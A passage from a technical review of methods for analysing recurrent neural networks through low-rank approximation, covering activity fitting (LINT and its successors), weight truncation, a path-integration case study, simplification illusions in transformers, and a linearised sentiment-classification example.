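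A low-rank network can instead learn to reproduce the original's outputs, including its mistakes and the time course of its answers. If the original is always right, this adds little to training on the task. Outputs also constrain the connectivity very weakly, as Ger and Barak showed for a linear rank-one network with one input and one output. Its four vectors I, m, n and w affect the output only through four overlaps: w with I, w with m, n with I and n with m. With 1,000 units, these vectors contain 4,000 adjustable numbers, so matching the outputs leaves almost all of the connectivity undetermined.

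The strictest target is the activity of every unit. Each unit in the reduced network must match the firing rate of the corresponding unit in the original throughout each trial, so there are N values to match at every time step. The optimiser doesn't use the readout, so task performance is a separate test. This target also does not fully determine the connectivity, mainly in n.

Some researchers fit a low-rank network to another model of the activity. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, used recordings of 240 neurons in the frontal cortex of rats that heard clicks from two speakers and turned towards the side with more clicks. Fitting a low-rank network directly to single-trial spikes is difficult, so they trained it to match both the latent dynamics that another method had inferred and the neurons' firing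 rates. With this approach, any error in the first model carries over into the low-rank network.

### How LINT works

Valente and colleagues call their method Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories, or LINT. It starts from the firing rate of each unit at each time step in each condition, where a condition is one combination of inputs. The rates can come from single trials or from averages over trials. The reduced network has the same number of units and receives the same inputs. An optimiser adjusts m, n and the input vectors to minimise

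L = Σ_c Σᵢ Σₜ [φ(xᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾(t)) − φ(x̂ᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾(t))]²

where x is the original's activation in condition c and x̂ is the reduced network's.

Because the loss compares firing rates, errors in units on the flat part of tanh barely change it. If a unit's activation is 2 in the original network and 3 in the fitted one, the rates are 0.964 and 0.995, and the mismatch adds only about 0.001 to the loss at that time step. But the unit's gain, the slope of tanh, is about seven times smaller at 3 than at 2. A close fit can therefore get some units' gains badly wrong, so anyone proposing gain modulation should also check the gains in the original network.

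Valente and colleagues repeat the fit at increasing ranks and look for the lowest rank beyond which the match to the original network's activity barely improves. They then attach the original readout to the low-rank network, giving the output Σᵢ wᵢ φ(x̂ᵢ), and measure how well it performs the task. They can reuse the readout because unit i has the same role in both networks.

Above rank one, W can be split into vectors m and n in many ways. Any invertible mixing of m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ leaves W unchanged if n⁽¹⁾ and n⁽²⁾ are mixed to compensate. LINT and *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (2021) both use the singular value decomposition to choose one version. This choice is a convention, so a researcher who gives κ₁ and κ₂ separate roles in the computation needs a further reason for doing so.

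### Why the weights differ when the activity matches

Valente and colleagues first tried LINT on networks with known connectivity. They trained low-rank networks of 512 units on four tasks, using the lowest rank that solved each task. They then fitted new networks of the same rank and size to the trained networks' activity.

| Task | Rank | Trajectory R² | Correlation of effective connectivity | Correlation of weights |
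|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The fitted networks followed the original trajectories closely and performed the tasks using the original readouts, but their individual weights correlated only moderately with the original weights.

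This is because activity reveals m and the input vectors much more directly than n. Once any initial activity outside the span of m and the input vectors has decayed, unit i's activation is a sum of the latent variables weighted by its entries in the vectors m, plus the filtered inputs weighted by its entries in the input vectors. If the latent variables and inputs vary enough, the unit's activity over time determines these weights, up to the mixing described above. A constant input is an exception because its effect looks the same as a fixed offset in the unit's activation.

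The vector n enters the dynamics only through the sum (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ). If two units have the same entries in m and in every input vector, they always fire at the same rate, so moving weight from one unit's entry in n to the other's changes nothing. More generally, the network's activity stays the same if n is changed by adding any vector perpendicular to all the firing patterns the network visits. In a simple task, the network visits patterns along only a few of the 512 possible directions, so most of n is undetermined. Plain gradient descent changes n only along the patterns visited during fitting, so n keeps its random starting values in the other directions.

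Valente and colleagues therefore compared effective connectivity. They split each n into a part within the span of the vectors m and I and a part perpendicular to that span, and kept only the first:

W_eff = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ n∥⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ

By this measure LINT recovered the connectivity almost perfectly in two tasks and very well in a third. The correlation was only 0.63 for delayed match-to-sample, even though that task had the best trajectory fit of the four.

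The definition is exact when units respond linearly, because the network's state then lies in the span of m and I, and any part of n perpendicular to that span contributes nothing to the sum. It also holds for large tanh networks in which every unit's entries come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In general, though, as Kim and colleagues point out, the nonlinearity moves the firing rates out of the span, so the discarded part of n can contribute to the sum.

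A rank-one network of two units, with no input, shows how much this can matter. Let m = (1, 2) and n = (8, −4). These vectors are perpendicular, so the effective connectivity is zero, and a network with zero connectivity would fall silent from any starting state. The latent variable actually obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + 4 tanh κ − 2 tanh 2κ

which has stable fixed points at κ ≈ ±1.78 as well as at zero. A larger network with half of its units of each type behaves in the same way. This may be part of the reason for the poor match in delayed match-to-sample, although Valente and colleagues did not test that explanation.

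Kim and colleagues showed the practical consequences using a rank-two network of 1,000 units in four clusters, which has four attractors. LINT recovered the attractors and the distribution of m, but the fitted n differed from the true n and depended on the random initialisation and training settings. Grouping the fitted units by their weights did not reveal the original four clusters. Silencing one true cluster in the original network leaves two attractors, but silencing a cluster from the LINT fit did not reproduce this effect.

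Their own method, Connector, uses LINT's m and latent trajectories but re-estimates n by regression. A penalty on large weights sets the part of n that the activity does not determine close to zero, and the method then adds random variation of a chosen size. Connector recovered the four clusters and the effect of silencing one when the variation had its true size. The user cannot determine that size from activity alone, so they must assume it or find other evidence for it. The regression also gives an alternative effective connectivity that accounts for the nonlinearity. When Kim and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of dynamics, similarity based on their definition was highest for pairs with matching dynamics. This was not the case for similarity based on Valente and colleagues' definition.

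### Fits to full-rank networks

Valente and colleagues then fitted low-rank networks to networks trained without any limit on rank, which answered every trial correctly in the context-dependent decision and delayed match-to-sample tasks. For the context-dependent task, rank-one networks accurately reproduced the original trajectories, and higher ranks improved the fit only slightly. Delayed match-to-sample needed rank two. In both tasks, the fitted networks answered correctly through the original network's readout, even though the fitting did not use the answers. Results were similar across original networks trained with different random seeds and settings. Truncating the original network's weights, the alternative approach, required a higher rank to do as well.

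An accurate rank-one fit is evidence against a ring mechanism in these particular networks, because the ring design of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic requires two latent variables. The fitted network's activity varies along five directions, one for each of the four inputs and one for m. Position along m tracks the accumulated evidence and therefore the choice, though nothing in the loss required the choice to be represented there.

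Valente and colleagues grouped the units by their fitted weights and found two populations with strong weights from the context cues. In each context, the cues moved the two populations to different parts of the tanh curve, so one population's gain rose while the other's fell. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues had already found this kind of gain modulation in low-rank networks trained to integrate evidence according to context (*The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, 2022). The same units in the original network showed the same pattern of gains. Its input weights did not show distinct groups, so without the fit it would have been hard to know which units to compare, or which to silence in the inactivation experiment that followed.

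Both tasks are easy to solve with few dimensions. Valente and colleagues also tested LINT on a harder one, the K-back task, in which a network receives a random number of pulses of +1 or −1 and must report the K-th most recent. The network has to hold K bits, so they expected it to need a rank of at least K. The rank that LINT identified rose linearly with K. In principle, though, a network could store K bits in one latent variable, as 2ᴷ attractors along a line, and Beiran and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a rank-one network can approximate such a flow. The linear growth therefore reflects how these trained networks organise their memory rather than a requirement of the task.

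Brain recordings cover only a small sample of neurons. Valente and colleagues imitated this by fitting networks to random subsets of a full-rank network's units. With every unit available, networks with unconstrained rank fitted the context-dependent task slightly better than rank-one networks. As the sample shrank, the rank-one networks' fit worsened less and was still good with as little as 1 per cent of the units. This is plausible for a one-dimensional computation, because each unit that responds to κ carries information about it, and the optimiser can enlarge the sampled units' entries in n so that a few of them provide the feedback that previously came from thousands. The weights between the sampled units then no longer resemble those in the original network, and missing units can also lead researchers to infer the wrong mechanism.

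### Fits to monkey recordings

Valente and colleagues also fitted recordings from two macaques doing the original version of the context-dependent task, with moving coloured dots. The recordings came from 727 neurons in one animal and 574 in the other, all in the frontal eye field, an area of the prefrontal cortex. The experimenters had not recorded the neurons simultaneously, so Valente and colleagues combined each neuron's average correct-trial responses in the 72 task conditions into one artificial population.

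Before the fit, the spikes were smoothed, the data were reduced to the 12 principal components that captured the most variance, and each neuron's mean response across conditions was subtracted. These steps removed much of the noise and everything that all conditions shared, including any common response to the start of a trial. The fit therefore applies only to the differences between conditions, in data that already had at most 12 dimensions.

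Valente and colleagues left eight randomly chosen conditions out of the fit and tested the model on those. Rank-one networks reached an R² of 0.66 for one monkey and 0.57 for the other, leaving 34 and 43 per cent of the variance unexplained. Higher ranks added little. The networks also did the task when given a linear readout. The brain recordings include no readout vector to copy, so this is a weaker test than the one for artificial networks, but it shows that the reproduced activity contains information about the choice. Purely statistical methods can fit the same recordings better, as Valente and colleagues acknowledge, but those methods do not produce a dynamical system that could generate the activity.

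The fit also required an assumption about inputs, which are known exactly in an artificial network but were not measured for these neurons. Valente and colleagues gave the model two noisy evidence signals and two context cues, as in their artificial task, and assumed that the recorded area, the frontal eye field, generates the choice itself. If another area made the decision and sent the result to the frontal eye field, the model might fit just as well, because it has no input that carries the choice and the optimiser would still have to create choice activity through recurrent connections. The rank-one fit therefore supports a one-dimensional account of how choice activity develops, but it can't establish where the brain makes the choice. Valente and colleagues suggest fitting models with different input structures to single-trial recordings and comparing the fits.

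In both monkeys, the fitted weights had heavy tails, meaning that a minority of neurons had very large weights. Silencing the neurons with small weights (570 of 727 in one animal and 389 of 574 in the other) hardly affected the fitted networks' performance. The fits cannot show whether the animals could also perform the task without these neurons.

### Noise, independent groups and changing weights

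A LINT network is deterministic, so it always produces the same trajectory from a given starting state and input. Repeated trials in a brain or a noisy network differ, and a deterministic model can account for these differences only through its starting state, its inputs or additional latent dimensions. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the equation for κ and fitted the size of the noise together with the connectivity.

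Fitting such a model means considering many trajectories that could have produced the data. Variational sequential Monte Carlo does this by tracking a set of candidate trajectories. At each time step it extends every candidate using both the network's prediction and the new observation, then weights the candidates by how well they explain that observation. It copies the more likely candidates and drops many of the others. The weights also give an estimate of how probable the data are under the network, and the optimiser adjusts the network to increase that estimate.

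Pals and colleagues tested the method on a noisy rank-two network trained to oscillate. The fitted network recovered the oscillation and the amount of noise, but its noise level was wrong when they used too few candidates or moved the candidates without using the data.

Pals and colleagues then fitted a stochastic low-rank network to one minute of electrical recordings from 64 channels on a human scalp. With three latent dimensions, it matched the accuracy of an earlier deterministic method that had needed 16. They suggest that the data come from simple dynamics with noise, which a deterministic model has to reproduce with complicated chaotic dynamics. The lowest rank that fits a data set therefore depends partly on whether the model allows noise, so it does not directly measure the rank of the system that produced the data.

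They also showed how to find every fixed point when φ consists of straight segments, whereas fixed-point searches normally find only the points that the optimiser happens to reach. With such a φ, the dynamics are linear within each region of state space, so solving one set of linear equations per region finds all the fixed points. A network of 100 units whose response curves each have one bend has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, far too many to check. But if the network has rank two and no input, its long-run activity lies in a plane that crosses at most 5,051 of them, and only those need to be checked. In one trained network with an approximate ring attractor, this method found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate search given the same amount of computation usually missed some.

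The method assumes that noise enters only along the vectors m. Pals and colleagues consider this reasonable for noise from unobserved inputs, but they chose it partly because it keeps the equation for κ simple. Independent noise in each unit would violate the assumption.

A fit to activity may also fail to separate the parts of a computation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, generated data from two independent three-dimensional systems and compared several low-rank methods, including LINT. All reconstructed the observed activity about equally well, with an R² of about 0.85, but recovered different latent dynamics. The team's own method, which penalises statistical dependence between groups of latent variables, was the most accurate. However, the data did contain two independent groups, and the team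 gave the method their correct number and size. In a network without such groups, the same penalty could favour a separation that does not exist.

*JEDI* (2026) drops the assumption that one set of weights must explain all of the data. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the vectors m and n for each trial from a short list of numbers, the context vector. It fits the hypernetwork and the context vectors together, using the same loss as LINT. Trials with similar dynamics can then share what the hypernetwork has learned without having identical weights.

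The test with known fixed points used a network that had to remember a direction and later respond in that direction. The fit reached an R² of 0.94, and the fixed points formed an approximate ring, as in the original. But the original network kept the same weights throughout the trial, and its fixed points changed because its inputs changed between phases. JEDI generates networks that receive no input, so it has to represent this change as a change in weights. Its fixed points correctly describe the dynamics in each phase, but a researcher who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the original network's weights changed between phases.

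### Checks on a fitted network

Researchers should leave whole conditions out of the fit, as Valente and colleagues did with the monkey data, because neighbouring time steps in a trial are so alike that a model can predict missing ones without having learned the dynamics. They should also use held-out conditions to choose the rank, since a higher rank can always fit the training data at least as well.

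Repeating the fit from several random starting points shows which features of the fitted network the data determine. Li and colleagues used ten starting points for each method, and Pals and colleagues trained 20 networks on the scalp recordings. With LINT, the attractors can stay the same from run to run while the clusters in n change, in which case the clusters are poor evidence about the original network.

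An unconstrained fit to the same data is a useful control. If it predicts held-out conditions much better than the low-rank fit, the chosen rank is probably too low. A low-rank fit that does as well or better suggests that the constraint has removed little that matters. In one JEDI experiment, both fits reproduced the activity of a 200-unit network under several kinds of input, but the unconstrained one generalised much less well between related inputs. The comparison favoured the low-rank fit because the experimenters had set its rank to five, the rank of the original network. When the original's rank is unknown, the researcher has to try several values.

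It also helps to run the whole procedure on a network with a known mechanism, with the same size, inputs and amount of data as the real case, because a fit can reproduce the activity closely and still get the effective connectivity wrong. In the delayed match-to-sample result, the trajectory R² was 0.98, but the effective connectivity correlated at only 0.63.

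## Truncating the trained weights and testing on new inputs

LINT fits new recurrent weights that produce activity similar to the original network's, without using the original weights. Truncation deletes the smaller components of the original weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so if the reduced network still does the task, it does so with connections that the original also has. But researchers truncate two different matrices, and the number of components they have to keep can differ between the two by a factor of ten or more.

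### The whole matrix or only the learned change

Truncating the whole matrix means keeping only the k largest components of its singular value decomposition:

W_k = s₁ m⁽¹⁾ n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + … + s_k m⁽ᵏ⁾ n⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ

All the vectors have length one, and sᵢ is the i-th largest singular value. No other matrix of rank k is closer to W than the truncated matrix, as measured by the total squared error of the entries. The truncated network is an ordinary low-rank network with k latent variables.

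The other operation uses the weights from before training. Training usually starts from a random matrix W₀, so the trained matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the change that training made. The researcher decomposes ΔW instead of W, keeps its R largest components, and adds the random weights back:

W₀ + ΔW_R

This matrix normally has full rank even when R is 1, because W₀ does. A small R means training changed the weights in a simple way, but it doesn't mean that a few latent variables can describe the network's dynamics. The operation also requires a record of W₀, which researchers can keep for an artificial network but don't have for a brain.

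Schuessler and colleagues trained networks of 256 units without limiting rank, then truncated the change that training had made to the weights. When the initial weights W₀ were zero, keeping two components of the change was enough for the pulse-memory task, four for the context-dependent decision task and six for delayed discrimination. When the initial weights were random, the rank needed to bring the loss below 5 per cent of its initial value was between 2 and 10 on all three tasks.

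They then compared the two operations in a larger network, an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what each unit stores and forgets. When they kept the initial random weights and added only ten components of the change from training, the network was as accurate as the fully trained one. When they truncated the whole matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the full rank to come close to that accuracy.

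Random matrix theory explains much of this difference. If the entries of W₀ are independent with variance g²/N, its singular values run smoothly from about 2g down to zero. Suppose training adds a single component that is unrelated to the random weights and has a singular value below g. In a large network, this learned component is spread thinly over many components of the sum, and none of the leading ones points along it. Truncating the sum therefore keeps the strongest random components and loses most of what the network learned. Subtracting W₀ first isolates the learned component.

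Training does not always produce low-rank weight changes. When Schuessler and colleagues used higher learning rates for the sentiment network, the change replaced the initial weights and had a much higher effective rank.

### What the random weights contribute

Schuessler and colleagues tested whether the random weights W₀ matter to the trained network by shuffling the entries of W₀ while leaving the learned change alone. The shuffled weights had the same statistics, but performance dropped sharply on all three tasks unless the random weights were very weak. The learned change therefore depended on the particular random weights present during training.

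A linear network shows why. Let it receive a constant input along I, and let training adjust W until the output z reaches a target. The settled output is

z = wᵀ (1 − W)⁻¹ I

where 1 is the identity matrix. Before training, the relevant inverse is M = (1 − W₀)⁻¹ = 1 + W₀ + W₀² + …, which adds up a signal's repeated passes through the random weights. The first step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

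(Mᵀw)(M I)ᵀ

This is a single outer product, so the change starts with rank one. M I is the activity that the input produces, and each entry of Mᵀw measures how much the output would change if the corresponding unit received slightly more input. Both depend on W₀, so the learned change is matched to the random weights from the start.

To first order, this match multiplies the size of the required change by 1 − g² and the learning time by (1 − g²)², compared with a network without random weights. For g = 0.6, these factors are 0.64 and 0.41. Shuffling or deleting W₀ after training, while keeping the learned change, reduces the output to about 41 per cent of the target. Simulations by Schuessler and colleagues followed this trend, with sizeable deviations for large targets.

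A network may also need random weights to learn a task. In another linear example, the network had to oscillate, and its input and readout used the same vector. Without random weights, gradient descent could build the weight change only from that vector, so the change had rank one, but an oscillation needs rank two. Learning failed with g = 0 and succeeded with g = 0.4 and 0.8, apart from a slight instability. A researcher who analyses ΔW alone may therefore miss part of the mechanism.

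### Why the largest components may be the wrong ones

In the context-dependent decision task, Valente and colleagues matched the original network's activity with a fitted network of rank 1, but truncating the whole weight matrix required rank 4 or 5. With other training settings, truncation required a much higher rank. Fitting can achieve a match at lower rank partly because an optimiser can adjust the remaining connections to compensate for the missing ones.

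Singular values also don't reflect which firing patterns occur in the network. At any moment, component i adds a drive of size sᵢ (n⁽ⁱ⁾ · φ(x)) along m⁽ⁱ⁾, where n⁽ⁱ⁾ · φ(x) is its overlap with the current firing pattern. A component with a singular value of 0.2 produces a drive of 1 if its overlap is 5. A component with a singular value of 4 produces a drive of only 0.4 if its overlap is 0.1, but the decomposition ranks it higher.

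Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, showed that truncating trained weights can badly impair performance. They trained networks of 100 units on the context-dependent task and on producing sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions captured over 95 per cent of the variance in activity, yet their two example networks needed 88 and 86 weight components to perform about as well as before truncation. Performance also didn't improve steadily with rank. One network did well on certain trials with 60 components but got half of them wrong with 61. The extra component had slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, and the later dynamics could not correct the resulting change in activity.

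They then ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. At each of more than a hundred states along the network's usual trajectories, they looked for the direction a whose removal from the columns of W would change the next step most. Removing a changes the recurrent drive by (aᵀWφ(x)) a, so the change is largest when a points along the drive Wφ(x). They combined these directions across states into a ranked list, and keeping 15 of them was enough for the context-dependent task and 29 for the sine waves.

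*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes low-rank approximation as often possible for networks trained on behavioural tasks. The results of Krause and colleagues support that, provided the researcher chooses the components by their effect. But the choice then depends on the states used to measure the effect. Directions found in one context worked poorly in the other, and directions from randomly chosen states did much worse than those from the usual trajectories. A reduced network built this way is reliable only near the sampled states, so it may fail when new inputs take the activity elsewhere.

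### A network that tracks its position

Hawes and Nolan (2026) tested truncated networks on new inputs in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. Their task required path integration, or estimating position by adding up one's own movements. A simulated agent moves along a track 200 units long, choosing at each time step to stop or go. Each forward step has a random length, which the network receives as a speed input. The agent earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. A cue marks this zone on half of the trials, and on the rest the agent must rely on its running total.

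The agent misses the reward zone if the network adds up speed with a consistent error of more than about 7 per cent. The network receives a signal when the agent leaves the starting area at position 30, which is 70 units from the middle of the reward zone, and the zone extends 5 units either side of its middle.

Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks by reinforcement learning, using 54 architectures with three random seeds each. About half learned the task well enough to analyse. They repeated the main activity experiments in 92 successful networks, but the figures below come from one representative network of 512 units.

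Its fixed points looked familiar, with a point attractor ahead of the agent's represented position during movement and an approximate line attractor that held the position during a stop. Even holding the position depended on the training inputs. When Hawes and Nolan trained another network only on nonzero speeds, it lost track of position as soon as they set the speed to zero.

#### Clamping the activity

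Their first intervention changed the activity but not the weights. At each time step, they converted the activity into principal components, set some of these to chosen values, and converted the result back. The altered activity then fed both the readout layers and the next time step.

The first two activity components tracked the agent's location. When Hawes and Nolan held these components at values typical of a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held them at values typical of the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. This is good causal evidence that the original network uses these two components to determine when the agent stops.

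They are only part of the mechanism, though. With the first four components, the network could track location but earned less reward. It needed 15 to earn more than 99 per cent of the reward, and more than 35 to reach that level at new speeds. The third component, which carried information about speed, seemed unimportant until the network was tested at new speeds.

The sixth component explained only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. Under the clamp, activity stayed on its usual trajectory and individual units kept their normal range of firing rates, so the clamp had not simply pushed the network into abnormal states. A reduced network that reproduced everything except this component would have an R² of about 0.96, within the range of the LINT fits to networks with known connectivity.

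Variance can be a poor measure of importance even in much simpler networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained feedforward networks to output two properties of a list of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

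Small groups of units could also affect behaviour more than expected from their share of the activity. In the path-integration network, Hawes and Nolan shifted the stopping position predictably by changing less than 2 per cent of the units when they chose them by their measured effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their weight in the principal components.

#### Truncating the weights

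Hawes and Nolan then truncated the whole recurrent matrix. Its first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others, and the corresponding left singular vectors closely matched the first two activity components. This pattern would suggest a low-rank mechanism.

Five weight components were enough for the network to earn over 75 per cent of the reward at the training speeds. The agent's first stops on uncued trials fell in the reward zone, although it made too many stops past the zone. The network needed at least 224 components to earn over 99 per cent.

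Truncation caused larger problems at new speeds, mostly on uncued trials. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 components earned no reward without the cue, because the agent overshot the zone or never stopped. At double speed, a network with only eight components made its first stops systematically too early, although it appeared to earn more reward than it had at the training speeds. Matching the full network's accuracy at that speed took more than 128 components.

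To find out what the weaker components contributed, Hawes and Nolan ran the network at constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. In the full network, activity along the first two weight components moved away from the value expected for the agent's true position, then returned on the next step. When they cut the weights to rank two just before that next step, the activity did not return. The remaining error depended on speed and location. Keeping four components reduced the error, but the network needed more than 224 to recover comparably to the full network.

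They also rewrote the weights as connections between components. The quantity m⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ W m⁽ʲ⁾ measures how strongly activity along m⁽ʲ⁾ drives activity along m⁽ⁱ⁾ at the next step. The first two components had strong self-feedback and received many weak inputs from the others. At half speed, removing either component's self-feedback reduced uncued reward to zero. Removing the weak inputs to either component also soon reduced it to zero, while removing inputs to the later components had little effect.

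Hawes and Nolan conclude that the two leading components hold a rough estimate of position and the many weaker ones correct its errors. A simpler explanation also fits their measurements. The input weights can spread the speed signal over many directions, and the next recurrent step then turns it into a change of position. The apparent error and correction may therefore be a single update that takes two steps. Under either explanation, the two leading components alone cannot track position accurately.

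The experiments don't show whether training produced the weaker components for this purpose. The networks started from random weights, and truncating the whole matrix also removes part of those. Schuessler and colleagues found low-rank learned changes that rely on the particular random weights, and a network with such a change could also need hundreds of components of the whole matrix. Truncating only the learned change would help distinguish these explanations. The result also doesn't show that path integration requires high rank, since a low-rank network trained from scratch might do it another way.

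A second task gave similar results. The agent had to find a reward zone in a two-dimensional maze, and Hawes and Nolan tested one of the five zones it had learned. With 64 weight components, the network earned the maximum reward both with and without the cue, but its routes were inefficient, especially without the cue, and its activity indicated location less accurately. As in the first task, cutting the weights to rank two prevented the correction after a change of speed, raising the error from under 0.2 to over 1.0 activity units.

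### The same problem in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no recurrent weights, but researchers simplify their internal activity in a similar way. Attention moves information between positions in a text. The network compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of earlier positions, and the position receives the most information from those whose keys match best.

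Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained networks did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had not occurred in training. When the nesting was deeper than in training, they were right about 75 per cent of the time.

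Friedman and colleagues projected the second layer's keys and queries onto their leading singular vectors. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which still did well. Grouping the keys and queries into clusters produced a similar gap. The leading dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, so the simplified networks tended to attend to brackets at the wrong depth, off by an even number of levels.

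A different simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the best-matching position, erred in the other direction. The simplified network behaved like the original on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. The original sometimes failed even when the correct bracket was the best match, because it gave too much attention to other positions. Anyone who used the simplified network to predict the original's failures would have missed these cases.

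Gaps also appeared in a more realistic setting. Simplified versions of transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code matched the original models' predictions more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. When one attention head that appeared to copy earlier words was simplified, agreement with the original model on repeated names was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

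Part of the problem may be that they calculated the leading dimensions from training examples. Including new kinds of examples in that calculation might preserve some of the missing features, but it would not help with a feature that matters yet contributes little variance, as in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues.

### Comparing the curves on familiar and new inputs

More generally, a simplified model may reproduce the original's behaviour without having learned its mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen range of causal questions about the original, with a stated measure of error. On this view, a report of 99 per cent agreement is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs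 and interventions used to measure that agreement.

A researcher can plot a truncated recurrent network's agreement with the original against rank, once for the training inputs and once for shifted inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying networks through their training, recommends shifts under which the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. Changing the speed in the path-integration task does this, because adding up speed still gives the right position while counting time steps does not. The original network should also perform well on the shifted inputs, because otherwise there is little successful behaviour for the reduced network to reproduce.

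Suppose the training curve levels off at rank 5 and the shifted curve keeps rising until rank 200. The gap is evidence that the rank-5 network lacks something that the original uses on the shifted inputs. The researcher can restore the missing components in groups to see which ones close the gap. Testing every rank, or at least many, reduces the risk of missing sudden jumps like those Krause and colleagues found.

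A reduced network should match the original's detailed behaviour as well as its score. The eight-component network at double speed earned a fairly good reward but stopped in the wrong places, and the transformer with simplified attention scored higher than the original. In both cases, a plot of task performance alone would have hidden a difference.

A gap can also appear because small errors matter more on the new inputs. At half speed, the agent takes twice as many steps to reach the reward, so a small error at each step has twice as long to build up. One control is to add random noise to the full network's weights until its agreement with the original on training inputs drops to the truncated network's level. If the noisy network shows the same gap on the new inputs, the difficulty of those inputs may be enough to explain it.

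If the gap remains after that control, the researcher can fit a new network of the same low rank to the original network's activity on both sets of inputs, then test it on a third set. A good match on the third set would mean that truncation had removed something a low-rank network can do. If the fit also fails after several attempts from different starting points, the proposed rank is probably too low.

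## Replacing the network with a linear model and a readout

A truncated network still consists of nonlinear units, so researchers usually have to simulate it to find out what it does. They can solve a linear model on paper, because each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs and the output is the sum of these effects.

A linear model can largely replace a network that reads a review word by word and classifies it as positive or negative. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that such networks do little more than keep a running count of positive and negative words. A year later, in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified what this count misses and used that finding to build a better word-count model.

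### From a network to a sum of word weights

Let uₜ be the vector that represents word t. After the last word, T, the readout gives z = w·x + b, and the network classifies the review as positive if z is above zero. Near a fixed point x* under zero input, a small displacement δx changes from one word to the next as

δxₜ₊₁ ≈ A δxₜ + B uₜ

Suppose the network starts at the fixed point. The first word moves it by Bu₁. The next step turns this displacement into ABu₁ and adds Bu₂, and so on. After T words the displacement is

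δx ≈ Σₜ A^(T−t) B uₜ

Each word has its own term, and T − t is the number of words that came after it. To see how long a word's effect lasts, split A into its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue λₐ has a right eigenvector rₐ, which is the direction of the lasting displacement, and a left eigenvector ℓₐ, which determines how much of a push goes into that direction. With ℓₐ·rₐ = 1, word t contributes

Σₐ λₐ^(T−t) (ℓₐ · Buₜ) rₐ

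If one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the rest are much smaller, only its term survives for all but the most recent words. Its left eigenvector is the selection vector s. Dropping the other terms and setting λ₁ to exactly 1 gives

z ≈ z* + Σₜ β(uₜ), with β(u) = (w·r₁)(s·Bu)

where z* is the readout at the fixed point. Every word in the vocabulary now has a fixed weight β, and the answer depends only on the total. This is a bag-of-words model, an old method of classifying text that adds up word weights and ignores word order.

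As evidence accumulates, the state moves along the line attractor, away from x*. The weights stay the same only if s·Bu and w·r₁ hardly change from one end of the line to the other. Researchers have to check this in the trained network.

### A three-word review

Here is an invented network with two units:

```
A = | 1  -0.5 |      r₁ = (1, 0)     w  = (1, 0)
    | 0   0.5 |      s  = (1, -1)    z* = 0
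```

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. Since w·r₁ = 1, each word's weight is simply s·Bu. The network reads "great but noisy":

| Word | Push Bu | Weight β | State after the word | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (3, 1) | +2 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| but | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| noisy | (−2, −1) | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The weights add to +1, so the review is positive. The two-unit network gives only 0.5 because the fast mode has not yet decayed. If the network keeps running without further words, its output rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The word "noisy" initially lowers the output by 2, but its lasting effect is −1.

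If the review is reversed to "noisy but great", the output is 2 after the last word and again settles at 1. A linear network can therefore give extra weight to recent words, which the sum of weights cannot do. Neither can handle "not bad", because "bad" adds the same amount whatever word comes before it.

### The line attractor in trained networks

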